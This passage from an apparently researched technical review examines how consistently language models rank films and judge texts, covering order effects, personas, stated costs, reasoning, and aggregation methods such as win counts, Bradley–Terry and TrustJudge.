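Making rankings less sensitive to order did not always improve the recommendations. The researchers measured the share of each user's three favourite candidates that reached the top five. For 30 films, that share rose from 43 to 50 percent, but for 30 books it fell from 53 to 44 percent, even though the book rankings also became less sensitive to order.

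RISE does not fix violations of alpha, because its top recommendation is the model's answer to "recommend exactly one" from the full menu. If that answer changes when an unchosen film is removed from the menu, RISE's top film changes too. The researchers measured only the effects of order, so their results are evidence for order invariance and not for IIA or alpha. Running RISE once over a whole catalogue and storing the result would satisfy those axioms as well, but so would storing any other ranking.

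### Rewording a judge's question

Most tests of how wording affects consistency use LLM judges and measure transitivity. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests to chatbots. The answers came from three models of similar ability, which makes the test harder. The same judge's preferences were intransitive on 8.4 percent of instructions when the models were close in ability and on 4.0 percent when they differed widely.

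The researchers tried six prompts on the close set. The plain prompt asked which answer was better. The others added a checklist, a request to reason before the verdict, permission to declare a tie, or some combination of these. For every prompt, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. They counted failures twice, once treating averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties and once without that band.

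| Prompt | Failures, near-even verdicts count as ties | Failures, no tie band | Instructions where order changed no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 68 | 23 | 217 |
| Checklist | 64 | 23 | 227 |
| Reasoning | 153 | 47 | 301 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 177 | 52 | 268 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 144 | 92 | 210 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 | 181 |

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvement from these templates as limited, but the counts are worse than that. Only the checklist reduced failures, by 4 out of 805 instructions, which could easily be due to chance, and the reduction disappears without the tie band. Every prompt that asked for reasoning at least doubled the failures in both counts.

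A checklist could in principle do much more to prevent cycles. GPT-4-Turbo wrote yes-or-no questions for each instruction. One might ask, for example, whether an answer covers every part of the request. If a judge gave each answer one point per "yes" and always preferred the higher total, its preferences could not form a cycle, because the totals would put the answers in order. But in the checklist prompt without reasoning, the judge saw the questions and gave its verdict immediately, so the verdict did not have to match the totals. Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklists were also too coarse to separate answers of similar quality.

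Their conclusion that allowing ties makes transitivity worse depends on how failures are counted. Without a checklist, allowing ties nearly doubled the failures when there was no tie band (47 to 92) but slightly reduced them when there was one (153 to 144). This is probably because prompts that allow ties produce exact ties, which forced-choice prompts rarely do, and ties that do not carry over count as failures. Using a tie band makes the comparison fairer because it applies the same test to the forced-choice prompts.

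Under the plain prompt, failures occurred on 67 of the 588 instructions where swapping the order changed at least one verdict, or about 11 percent. There was only one failure on the other 217. Xu and colleagues also compared averaging both orders with using a random order for each pair. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced failures by 17 to 44 percent across four sets of models. The smallest reduction was in the close set, where the checklist reduced failures by a further 6 percent.

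Averaging did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, in the same way. Position affected its verdicts on more than 96 percent of instructions, so averaging the two verdicts often gave a score near 0.5, which the tie band counts as a tie. Its failure rate was 21 to 23 percent with the band and 2 percent or less without it. For a judge that answers mainly by position, measured transitivity depends largely on how the researcher treats ties.

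### Roles and personas

Telling a model to play a role can change its preferences, and some evidence suggests that it also makes them less consistent. Much of this evidence comes from economics, where researchers ask a model to divide a budget between two goods at changing prices. If the model buys bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, it reveals a preference for A. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of such preferences leads from A to B, the model must not buy B when A costs less. GARP is close to transitivity, but it applies to purchases under a budget, not to choices from a menu of films.

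*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent, and scored its purchases with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). An index of 1 means no contradictions, or at most borderline ones. An index of 0.9 means the contradictions disappear once the researcher ignores alternatives that cost more than 90 percent of the budget. The basic agent averaged 0.916, the economist 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127.

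The study's other results undermine these figures. It reports 99 GARP violations for the basic agent, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert, each from 100 sets of 25 decisions. If those numbers count sets with a violation, the personas hardly changed how many sets were inconsistent. The biotechnology expert would also have 12 sets without a violation, each with an index of 1, so the other 88 would have to average about 0.008 for the overall average to be 0.127. When purchases use up the whole budget, an index that low requires the price of some good to differ about a hundredfold between rounds. Unspent budgets or misread answers may therefore explain part of the result.

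The study's comparison with earlier work has a similar problem. It lists 3 violations and an average index of 0.873 for the GPT model tested in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). But if 97 of 100 sets had no violations, the average could not be below 0.97. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' averages were above 0.997. Andrews also cites Wen as showing that personas substantially reduce compliance with GARP, a claim supported by the index but not by the violation counts.

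Chen and colleagues found no such effect from demographic roles. Assigning an age or gender left the model's consistency scores much the same, although rewording the choice did affect them. The 2023 study used simpler roles than Wen's professional ones, so it does not directly contradict Wen's study.

A role can also change a model's preferences without making them inconsistent. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, and that its choices shifted differently when it gave advice to someone of that age. Telling it directly to be more or less averse to risk or loss had no reliable effect. A film recommender might likewise rank films differently when it speaks as the user than when it advises the user. Andrews proposes testing consistency within one fixed role, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

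PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency* comes closest to testing how prompts affect choices from menus. It is unreviewed software documentation, so its results need independent confirmation. It had GPT-4o-mini choose from 60 menus, each listing two to four of five Python packages, under five system prompts (standing instructions given before the question). It then checked whether a single ranking could explain all 60 choices, which tests alpha and transitivity together.

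At temperature 0, a single ranking explained every choice under each of four prompts. A fifth prompt, describing a careful engineer who values stability, produced one violation. It also changed the most frequent choice from the newer package httpx to the older requests. A prompt describing an innovative developer moved the choices towards more modern packages and caused no violations. At temperature 0.7, which makes answers more random, the choices made with no system prompt also didn't fit a single ranking, but would have if two of the 60 were removed. One violation in one small test is not enough evidence to conclude that cautious prompts cause inconsistency.

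None of these studies measures IIA or alpha in a recommender before and after a prompt change, or tests the obvious instruction to compare two films as if the others were not there. They therefore don't show whether rewording the prompt can stop an added film from changing a recommendation.

### Telling the model what to value

A user can also state how much each outcome matters and ask the model to choose accordingly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this in medical diagnosis. For each case, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers checked whether the decisions minimised expected loss, given the model's own estimate of the chance of illness, rather than whether they satisfied transitivity or IIA.

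Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed illness as a loss of 4, and deferring as a loss of 0.5. If the chance of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring. A consistent model should rule out illness when p is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it when p is above 50 percent, and defer in between.

Yamin and colleagues asked four models for their probabilities and their decisions in separate questions, and calculated which costs best explained the decisions. They then put specific costs in the prompt and repeated the calculation. The implied costs usually moved in the requested direction, but some moved too little, some moved too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. Asking the models to describe their own costs could not replace the calculation, because the stated costs predicted only 24 to 60 percent of their decisions.

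The table gives the share of decisions that minimised expected cost, using the costs that best fitted each model's decisions under that prompt. A model can therefore score well even if it ignores the costs the user stated.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Costs stated | Model's own probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
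| Llama-4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |

Stating the costs made Llama-4 Scout much more consistent, had little effect on two other models and made GPT-5 with minimal reasoning somewhat less consistent. Adding the probability that each model had given in a separate conversation made all four more consistent. Having that probability makes the task easier, because the model can compare one number with a threshold instead of weighing the clinical evidence again.

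But adding the probability also changed the models' implied preferences. With an ordinary prompt, some models deferred almost every case in some settings. When the prompt included a probability, they deferred less often, as if they had become more averse to deferring, even though the only addition was an estimate they had already made.

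## Reasoning before answering

If supplying a probability makes a model's decisions more consistent, reasoning might help by letting the model work out such numbers itself. Chain-of-thought prompting asks an ordinary language model to write out its steps before answering. A reasoning model is further trained to do this, and users can often switch its "thinking" on or off. The evidence on consistency is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts made older judges less transitive, while Tak and colleagues found that thinking made newer models comply better with four axioms of rational choice.

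### Older judges became less transitive

Liu and colleagues asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to make three kinds of comparison: which summary is more coherent, which document is more relevant to a query, and which event in a story happens later. Each model answered both directly and with a chain-of-thought prompt. In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, reasoning lowered s_tran(5), the share of five-item sets whose comparisons contain no cycle. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on document relevance, where the score stayed the same.

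When the models reasoned before answering, Llama-3-8B's score on summaries fell from 91.0 to 65.0 and DeepSeek-chat-v2's fell from 93.1 to 79.4. On document relevance, DeepSeek's score fell only slightly, from 95.1 to 94.2. The table shows scores averaged over all ten models, with the direct answer first and the reasoned answer second.

| Task | Transitivity, s_tran(5) | Verdict unchanged by swapping | Agreement with human labels |
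|---|---|---|---|
| Summary coherence | 90.8 → 64.1 | 66.2 → 63.8 | 65.6 → 65.5 |
| Document relevance | 87.2 → 72.4 | 70.1 → 74.3 | 61.0 → 59.7 |
| Order of events | 92.8 → 69.6 | 77.7 → 73.0 | 68.4 → 62.2 |

Random answers would score about 12 on transitivity, so the reasoned answers were still far from random. With reasoning, the judges agreed with people on summaries as often as before, but their verdicts were much less consistent with one another. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger judge, where their reasoning prompt doubled the number of intransitive cases even though it made the verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options.

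Liu and colleagues suggest that each chain of reasoning may apply a different standard, though they did not test this. For example, a judge might compare summaries A and B on flow, B and C on relevance, and C and A on the order of the facts. The three verdicts could then form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) even if the judge's rating of each summary on each standard never changed.

### Sampling and position as rival explanations

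The drop could also come from randomness in sampling. Liu and colleagues do not state the temperature for this comparison. They report a temperature of 0.7, but only for a separate experiment in which each model reasoned through the same question ten times.

Even at equal temperatures, direct answers and answers given after reasoning could differ in how random they are. When a model answers directly, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" and take the more likely one, and the paper's procedure for finding cycles counts a summary as preferred when its probability is at least one half. When a model reasons first, the reasoning is a random sample unless the model always writes the most likely next word, and the final answer depends heavily on which reasoning was sampled.

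This difference alone could produce a drop of the size that Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose five summaries have Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Taking the likelier answer for every pair gives an s_tran(5) of 100, but sampling one answer per pair according to the same scores gives about 59, a little below the averages for reasoned answers in the table.

Liu and colleagues also found that models whose answers agreed more often across the ten chains were more transitive. This fits both the sampling explanation and their own, because a model whose standard varies from chain to chain will also give conflicting answers. Taking the majority answer over many repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. It would remove most cycles caused by noise, but not those caused by a model always judging one pair by flow and another by relevance.

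Chawla and colleagues asked repeatedly and found more intransitivity than noise around one ranking could explain, but their results do not tie it to reasoning. On moral dilemmas, their method fitted the most rankings to two of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1 14B (about 4.9) and GPT-OSS 20B (about 3.9), both of which were trained in reasoning. On jokes, however, it fitted more rankings to OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 31B than to either of those models. The method also becomes less reliable at around five rankings.

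Position bias may explain part of the drop. When a test shows items in a fixed order, a habit of picking the first item inflates the transitivity score, so the score can fall if reasoning weakens that habit. On document relevance, the five models least sensitive to order when answering directly lost at most 10.5 points of transitivity, while the other five lost between 17 and 31. But the models most sensitive to order also tend to be weaker, so more erratic reasoning may also explain their larger losses. Position bias cannot explain the whole drop, since Xu and colleagues averaged both orders and still found more failures with reasoning.

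*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links intransitivity to indecision between texts of similar quality. Across the LLM judges it tested, the share of intransitive triples had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the texts. In most failures, the judge tied A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Indecision does not explain Liu and colleagues' results on document relevance well, because transitivity fell by 15 points while sensitivity to order also decreased.

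Newer models also seem to produce fewer cycles, but some of the difference comes from position bias in the weaker ones. On tasks taken from Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles, which weakened to −0.60 when they left out models with a strong position bias. On GDPval, a set of workplace tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could be due to chance.

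### Models trained to reason

In Tak and colleagues' tests of the four axioms, the models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example of the choice | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The same answer both times |
| Transitivity | Every pair from three options: a lie that saves a life, silence that costs a life, a truth that costs a life | Three answers that fit one ranking |
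| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a gamble between $30 and $10 as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 | A single switch between the sure amount and the gamble |
| Lottery independence | Two gambles, then the same two mixed with a third | No reversal of the preference |

The completeness test mainly measures order invariance, because a model fails if swapping the options changes its choice. None of the four tests measures independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), since every question offers only two options.

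Models with thinking enabled complied more often than models without it, across several model families and sizes. The paper's text does not give the size of the gain. Tak and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so random sampling cannot have affected the comparison.

The continuity and lottery questions also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. Thinking may therefore improve compliance on those questions by helping a model follow the instruction and do the arithmetic, rather than by making its own preferences more coherent. Some questions also needed very little arithmetic. For example, one mixed pair offers a 67 percent chance of $30, otherwise $10, against a 67 percent chance of $20, otherwise $10, so a model only has to compare $30 with $20.

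Tak and colleagues told models to act as if they felt anger, joy, sadness or fear, or produced a similar effect by changing the models' internal activations. Both methods made the models' preferences slightly less consistent, and stronger emotions had a larger effect. The models' choices changed much more than their consistency did. When prompted to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount.

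Other work on order invariance suggests that training in reasoning makes a difference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested whether irrelevant changes, including a change of order, altered judges' verdicts with thinking on and off. Average consistency rose from 83–91 percent with thinking off to 91–94 percent with it on, excluding tests that made answers longer. But when Buchanan and Foster used a chain-of-thought prompt with four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, position bias grew in all four. On their measure, where 0 means no bias, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Qwen 3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, which means it switched to favouring the opposite position.

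### Gambles a model can calculate

Two choices between gambles show how calculation can restore lottery independence. In the first, the model can have 3,000 for sure or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In the second, it can have a 25 percent chance of 3,000 or a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

The second choice is the first one mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing. A quarter of 100 percent is 25 percent, and a quarter of 80 percent is 20 percent. Lottery independence therefore requires the same preference both times. A chooser who likes certainty might take the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second, but no way of valuing the prizes can justify both. If u is the value of a prize and nothing is worth 0, the two choices imply:

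- u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)
- 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000)

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

A model that computes expected values avoids the contradiction. In the first choice, the chance of 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200, compared with 3,000 for the alternative. In the second, the expected values are 800 and 750, so the model picks the chance of 4,000 both times. Its choices stay consistent for any mixture, because mixing two gambles with the same third gamble multiplies the difference between their expected values by a positive number, which doesn't change which is larger.

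The model doesn't have to be indifferent to risk to be consistent. Suppose it values a prize at the square root of its amount. The sure 3,000 is then worth 54.8 and its alternative 50.6, while the 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 13.7 and its alternative 12.6. This more cautious model chooses the 3,000 option both times, and it is just as consistent because it uses the same formula throughout. The formula also values each gamble independently of the other options, so the model's choices satisfy transitivity and IIA as well.

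Tak and colleagues found that thinking models tended to maximise expected value even when not prompted to. Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. Its choices were less orderly when the question did not supply a formula. When it chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, the extra money needed for it to choose the later sum fell as the delay grew longer.

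One of the paper's examples of reasoning shows how this can happen. Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It considered several interest rates, the cost of waiting, and the advantage of having money sooner, then answered "Indifferent". Even when choosing between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent".

### Films have no expected value

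A question about *Alien* and *Fargo* states no payoffs or probabilities. A model can still make up scores for suspense, humour and realism and add them up, but it also needs a weight for each quality. If it generates new weights in each conversation, they may differ from one conversation to the next.

Adding a film can make this worse. Suppose the model compares *Alien* and *Fargo* mainly on suspense and picks *Alien*. Adding *Heat*, which has a realistic heist, may lead the model to give realism more weight and rank *Fargo* above *Alien*. That violates IIA even if the model's judgments of each film's suspense and realism have not changed. Reasoning could prevent the reversal only if it led the model to use the same weights for both menus.

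In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis results, GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt was less consistent at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. When the prompt included GPT-5's own estimate of the chance of illness, the model was more consistent at high effort than at minimal effort.

But the contrast between calculable and subjective choices does not explain every result. The order of events in a story is a matter of fact, yet chain-of-thought prompts lowered transitivity by 23 points on that task. Ajayi and colleagues tested preferences between statements with no stated payoffs, and all three GPT-5.4 models did better with reasoning on. However, the statements differed in one desirable feature at a time, which may have given the models a stable standard.

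*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) studied a more subjective choice, between a standard and a premium version of the same product. Before each question, a short text presented the purchase either as something to enjoy or as a practical matter. On average, the 12 models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text stressed enjoyment. Turning on thinking did not reduce this effect in any of four Qwen 3 models, and significantly increased it in the 8B and 14B models.

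The thinking runs used a temperature of 0.6 and the others used 0, but this difference is unlikely to explain the increase, because extra randomness usually pulls choices towards an even split. The effect is not clearly an inconsistency, since someone buying a treat may well want the better version. Sun and colleagues never changed the number of options, so they did not directly test IIA.

In an experiment on preferences about countries, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that context had statistically significant effects on Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons with reasoning and 41 of 60 without it. The effects were larger with reasoning, but fewer were significant because reasoning increased the random variation even more. A user who asks once would get an answer affected by both.

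Wasson and colleagues call the effect of reasoning on transitivity an open question. They kept reasoning off in their study of moral choices because they could not read answer probabilities directly once a model had written out its reasoning. Repeated sampling could estimate those probabilities instead, but it would take more computation. Asking their 126 questions 50 times in each order would require 12,600 answers per model.

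*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) directly tests the effect of adding options, using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and a rival by more than random variation could explain. However, the questions had correct answers rather than asking for preferences, and the study tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) itself, not whether reasoning affects it.

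None of these studies varies the size of a film menu and compares the same model's choices with and without reasoning. Such a test could be small. Four films make eleven menus of two or more films, and showing each menu in every possible order takes 60 questions. Asking each question 20 times with reasoning and 20 times without, at the same temperature, would take 2,400 answers for each described user. The results would separate violations of IIA and contraction consistency from the effects of order and random variation, and show whether reasoning reduces any of them.

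## Computing the choice outside the model, or scoring each item alone

Better prompts and longer reasoning can't guarantee consistent choices, because the model still makes the final choice. A program outside the model can guarantee that the choices satisfy certain axioms, whatever the model answers. It can ask the model many small questions and compute the choice from the answers, or it can have the model score each film without seeing the others. Because of this guarantee, prompting and fine-tuning should be judged against these methods.

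### Turning pairwise answers into a ranking

Most of these methods begin by asking about every pair in both orders. Suppose a recommender picks *Alien* over *Fargo* with a probability of 0.9 when *Alien* comes first in the question and 0.4 when it comes second. Karnysheva and colleagues compare the two answers and record a tie if they conflict, as they would here. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, who work with LLM judges, average the two probabilities instead:

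p′ = (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.65

Averaging still favours *Alien*, while declaring a tie discards that information. Either rule guarantees order invariance, meaning that the verdict on a pair is the same whichever film comes first. But verdicts on different pairs can still form cycles, and the program needs another rule to turn them into a ranking.

One such rule is to count wins. In Karnysheva and colleagues' version, called Pairwise-Score, a film gets one point for each film it beats and half a point for each tie. Ranking by win–loss rate gives the same order:

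win–loss rate = (wins − losses) ÷ (number of other films)

A film that beats two others and loses to one has a rate of +1/3. Like any set of scores, these rates give a ranking without cycles.

A Bradley–Terry model can rank the films instead. If s is a film's score, the model predicts:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The fitting program adjusts the scores until each film's expected number of wins under this formula equals its actual number. If the model has compared every pair equally often, ranking the films by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The two rankings can differ when some comparisons are missing, because Bradley–Terry accounts for the strength of each film's opponents.

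Qian and colleagues extend the model to panels of several judges. They divide the difference in scores by a number fitted to each judge, so an inconsistent judge has less influence on the ranking. The method needs no human labels, and in their tests it consistently outperformed a plain average over the judges.

### Merging cycles into ties

Karnysheva and colleagues also propose treating the films in a cycle as equally good. Their program draws an arrow from one film to another if the model rates the first at least as good as the second, so a tie produces arrows in both directions. If a path of arrows leads from *Alien* to *Fargo* and another leads back, the program puts the two films in the same group, called a strongly connected component, and treats them as tied. All arrows between two groups point the same way, so the groups form a ranking.

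This removes every cycle, but one inconsistent answer can erase a whole ranking. Suppose a model ranks 40 films consistently, except that it picks the last film over the first. Its preferences then form a cycle through all 40 films, so they all end up in one group.

Karnysheva and colleagues tested both rules in a car assistant that decides which of 40 personal objects, such as an umbrella or a laptop, matters most for a trip. They used three models from 2023 and 23 contexts that combined destinations and weather. They compared the results with the preferences of a model user, who sorted the objects into three or four groups for each context. The table shows how many of this user's strict preferences each method reproduced with its best-scoring prompt.

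| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own pairwise answers | 80% | 76% | 21% |
| Win counts | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| Cycles merged into ties | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| Separate score for each object | 67% | 58% | 54% |

Win counts did slightly better than the raw answers from GPT-4 and Gemini, and much better than those from Llama 2. Merging cycles did badly because it left only about two groups of objects for GPT-4 and Gemini, and about one for Llama 2.

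Merging cycles came out best on another measure, a distance from the user's preferences that counts a missing or unwanted tie as half a reversed pair. Lower is better, and merging cycles scored between 167 and 177, while win counts scored between 242 and 254. But Llama 2 scored 177 with merged cycles even though it averaged only 1.04 groups over 23 contexts, which means that it treated all 40 objects as equal in every context but one. Most of the method's advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from declaring ties, and little from the models' preferences.

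### Breaking ties with probabilities

Ties can also violate transitivity, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most transitivity violations by LLM judges are of this kind. The standard procedure makes them more likely because it records a tie whenever the judge picks a different winner after the two items are shown in the opposite order.

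TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities to break these ties. For each order, the program reads the probability of each verdict (X better, Y better or tie). It adds the probabilities from the two orders and picks the verdict with the largest total, as in this made-up example:

| Verdict | X shown first | Y shown first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X better | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Y better | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
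| Tie | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Because X wins in one order and Y in the other, the standard procedure would record a tie, but TrustJudge picks X. An alternative version keeps the verdict from whichever order of the two texts has the lower perplexity, meaning it is more predictable to the model. Adding probabilities usually reduced violations more, although the perplexity version did better with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

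The test used answers from many language models to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The researchers drew sets of five answers and counted how many sets had at least one transitivity violation. They also checked how often pairwise verdicts exactly matched human-verified reference verdicts.

| Judge | Sets of five with a violation | Verdicts matching the reference |
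|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Each cell gives the figure for the standard procedure first, then the figure for TrustJudge. TrustJudge also reduced violations from 64.0 to 18.5 percent in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained in reasoning.

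Guessing in place of ties could produce some of the gain in matching verdicts, which weakens it as evidence. A tie counts as wrong when the reference verdict has a winner, so replacing those ties with coin flips would make about half of them right. The drop in violations is too large for coin flips to explain, because random verdicts without ties would produce a cycle in 88 percent of sets of five.

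TrustJudge does not guarantee transitivity, since the totals can still favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A program could rank the answers by their wins to remove the remaining cycles. The results cover LLM judges and transitivity, and the researchers did not test whether adding an option changes a verdict.

### Correcting answers that others could exploit

According to Andrews, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) shows that contradictions in a language model's preferences and probabilities leave it open to exploitation, and it too proposes correcting the model's inconsistent answers after the model has given them. Andrews does not report how well the correction worked.

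A money pump exploits a cycle of preferences. Suppose an agent buys cinema tickets for a user and follows a model that prefers *Alien* to *Fargo*, *Fargo* to *Heat* and *Heat* to *Alien*. If the agent holds a ticket for *Heat*, a trader can charge it a dollar to swap for *Fargo*, another to swap for *Alien* and a third to swap back to *Heat*. The agent then has its original ticket and three dollars less. If a program first turns the preferences into a fixed ranking, the agent pays only for swaps that move it up the ranking, so the trading has to stop.

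An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can be sold a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a user will like *Alien* and a 50 percent chance that the user won't. An agent that treats these as fair prices would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the user likes the film, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if not. It would pay $1.10 in total and get back $1. Dividing both probabilities by their sum gives about 55 and 45 percent, which removes the guaranteed loss.

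Checking whether probabilities are coherent requires more computation as the number of events grows. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the models' incoherence tenfold. Making the probabilities coherent would not stop an added film from changing a recommendation, because coherence is a separate requirement from the axioms for menus.

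### Why a consistent ranking can still reverse a choice

Rank aggregation removes cycles from each ranking, but it does not by itself satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose a model gives these answers about four films, the same in both orders:

- *Alien* beats *Fargo*.
- *Fargo* beats *Heat* and *Casablanca*.
- *Heat* beats *Alien* and *Casablanca*.
- *Casablanca* beats *Alien*.

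A program that counts wins over all four films gets the following result.

| Film | Wins | Losses | Win–loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fargo* | 2 | 1 | +1/3 |
| *Heat* | 2 | 1 | +1/3 |
| *Alien* | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| *Casablanca* | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |

When the program counts wins among *Alien*, *Fargo*, *Heat* and *Casablanca*, *Fargo* ranks above *Alien*. If the user's menu contains only *Alien* and *Fargo*, *Alien* ranks higher because it wins the only comparison. Adding *Heat* and *Casablanca* therefore reverses the preference between the first two films, which violates IIA. The model's pairwise answers are the same for both menus. The reversal comes from the counting, because *Fargo* gains two wins against the added films while *Alien* gains none.

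A Bradley–Terry model gives the same reversal. Fitted to all six comparisons, it puts *Fargo* 1.10 points above *Alien*, which implies *Fargo* would win 75 percent of the comparisons between them. But the language model picked *Alien* in both orders. Fitted to the two-film menu alone, the Bradley–Terry model ranks *Alien* higher.

Merging cycles doesn't avoid the problem either. The four films form a single group, so the program treats them all as tied, but *Alien* wins outright in the two-film menu.

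When every comparison has a winner, a strict reversal by win counts needs at least four films. With three, a cycle gives every film one win, so they all tie. With four, 24 of the 64 possible answer patterns contain a reversal like this one. A model whose answers contain few cycles would produce such patterns much less often than 24 times in 64.

Counting separately for each menu doesn't fully restore transitivity either. Each menu's ranking has no cycles, but on a two-film menu the count repeats the model's answer, so a tester who offers the films in pairs would still find that *Alien* beats *Fargo*, *Fargo* beats *Heat* and *Heat* beats *Alien*.

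### Fixing the ranking over the whole catalogue

The reversal disappears if the program counts wins over the whole catalogue once and uses those totals for every menu. Karnysheva and colleagues define Pairwise-Score this way. In the example, *Fargo* has two wins and *Alien* one, so the program recommends *Fargo* from a menu of just these two films and still ranks it above *Alien* when the menu includes others. Like a stored list that the model writes itself, this method satisfies transitivity, IIA and contraction consistency. If the program returns every film that ties for the highest total, it also satisfies expansion consistency.

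The price is that the program now overrules the model, which picked *Alien* over *Fargo* in both orders. Some overruling is unavoidable when the pairwise answers form a cycle. Aggregation methods differ in which answers they give up:

| Method, applied to all four films | Answers kept | Turned into ties | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win counts or Bradley–Terry | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cycles merged into ties | 0 | 6 | 0 |
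| Ranking with the fewest reversals | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is *Fargo*, *Heat*, *Casablanca*, *Alien*. It contradicts only the answer that *Alien* beats *Fargo*. Finding such a ranking is easy for four films but can take a very long time for a large catalogue.

A fixed ranking keeps choices consistent when the menu changes, but not when the catalogue does. If a film service starts with *Alien* and *Fargo* and later acquires *Heat* and *Casablanca*, a new count moves *Fargo* above *Alien*. Inserting each new film into the old order avoids this, but then the ranking depends on the order in which the films arrived.

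### Scoring each film alone

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem if the model never sees one film while scoring another. Let g(u, x) be the score of film x for user u. From any menu, the program recommends the film with the highest score. *Alien* ranks above *Fargo* exactly when

g(u, *Alien*) > g(u, *Fargo*)

*Heat* doesn't appear on either side of the comparison, so adding it to the menu or the catalogue cannot change the result. This proves IIA. Transitivity holds because the scores are numbers, and order invariance holds because a film's score doesn't depend on its place in a list.

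The proof requires that the description of the user stay the same whatever the menu contains, and that each score be repeatable. A model that samples its answers might give *Alien* an 8 today and a 7 tomorrow, but a program can prevent this by storing each score. The proof does not cover the independence axiom for lotteries.

Ties are a practical weakness of scoring each item alone. When Karnysheva and colleagues asked for a separate integer score for each of the 40 objects, the models sorted them into only about four tied groups. A recommender with ten films tied at the top must still show one first. Choosing the first one in the menu makes the recommendation depend on order again, and asking the model to compare the tied films can violate IIA again. A fixed rule, such as preferring the older film, keeps the choices consistent but has little to do with the user's taste.

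TrustJudge reduces such ties in scores for texts. It has the judge score each text out of 100, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. On a five-point scale, for example, two texts might both have 4 as their most likely score, with a probability of 60 percent. If the other 40 percent is on 5 for one text and on 3 for the other, their averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

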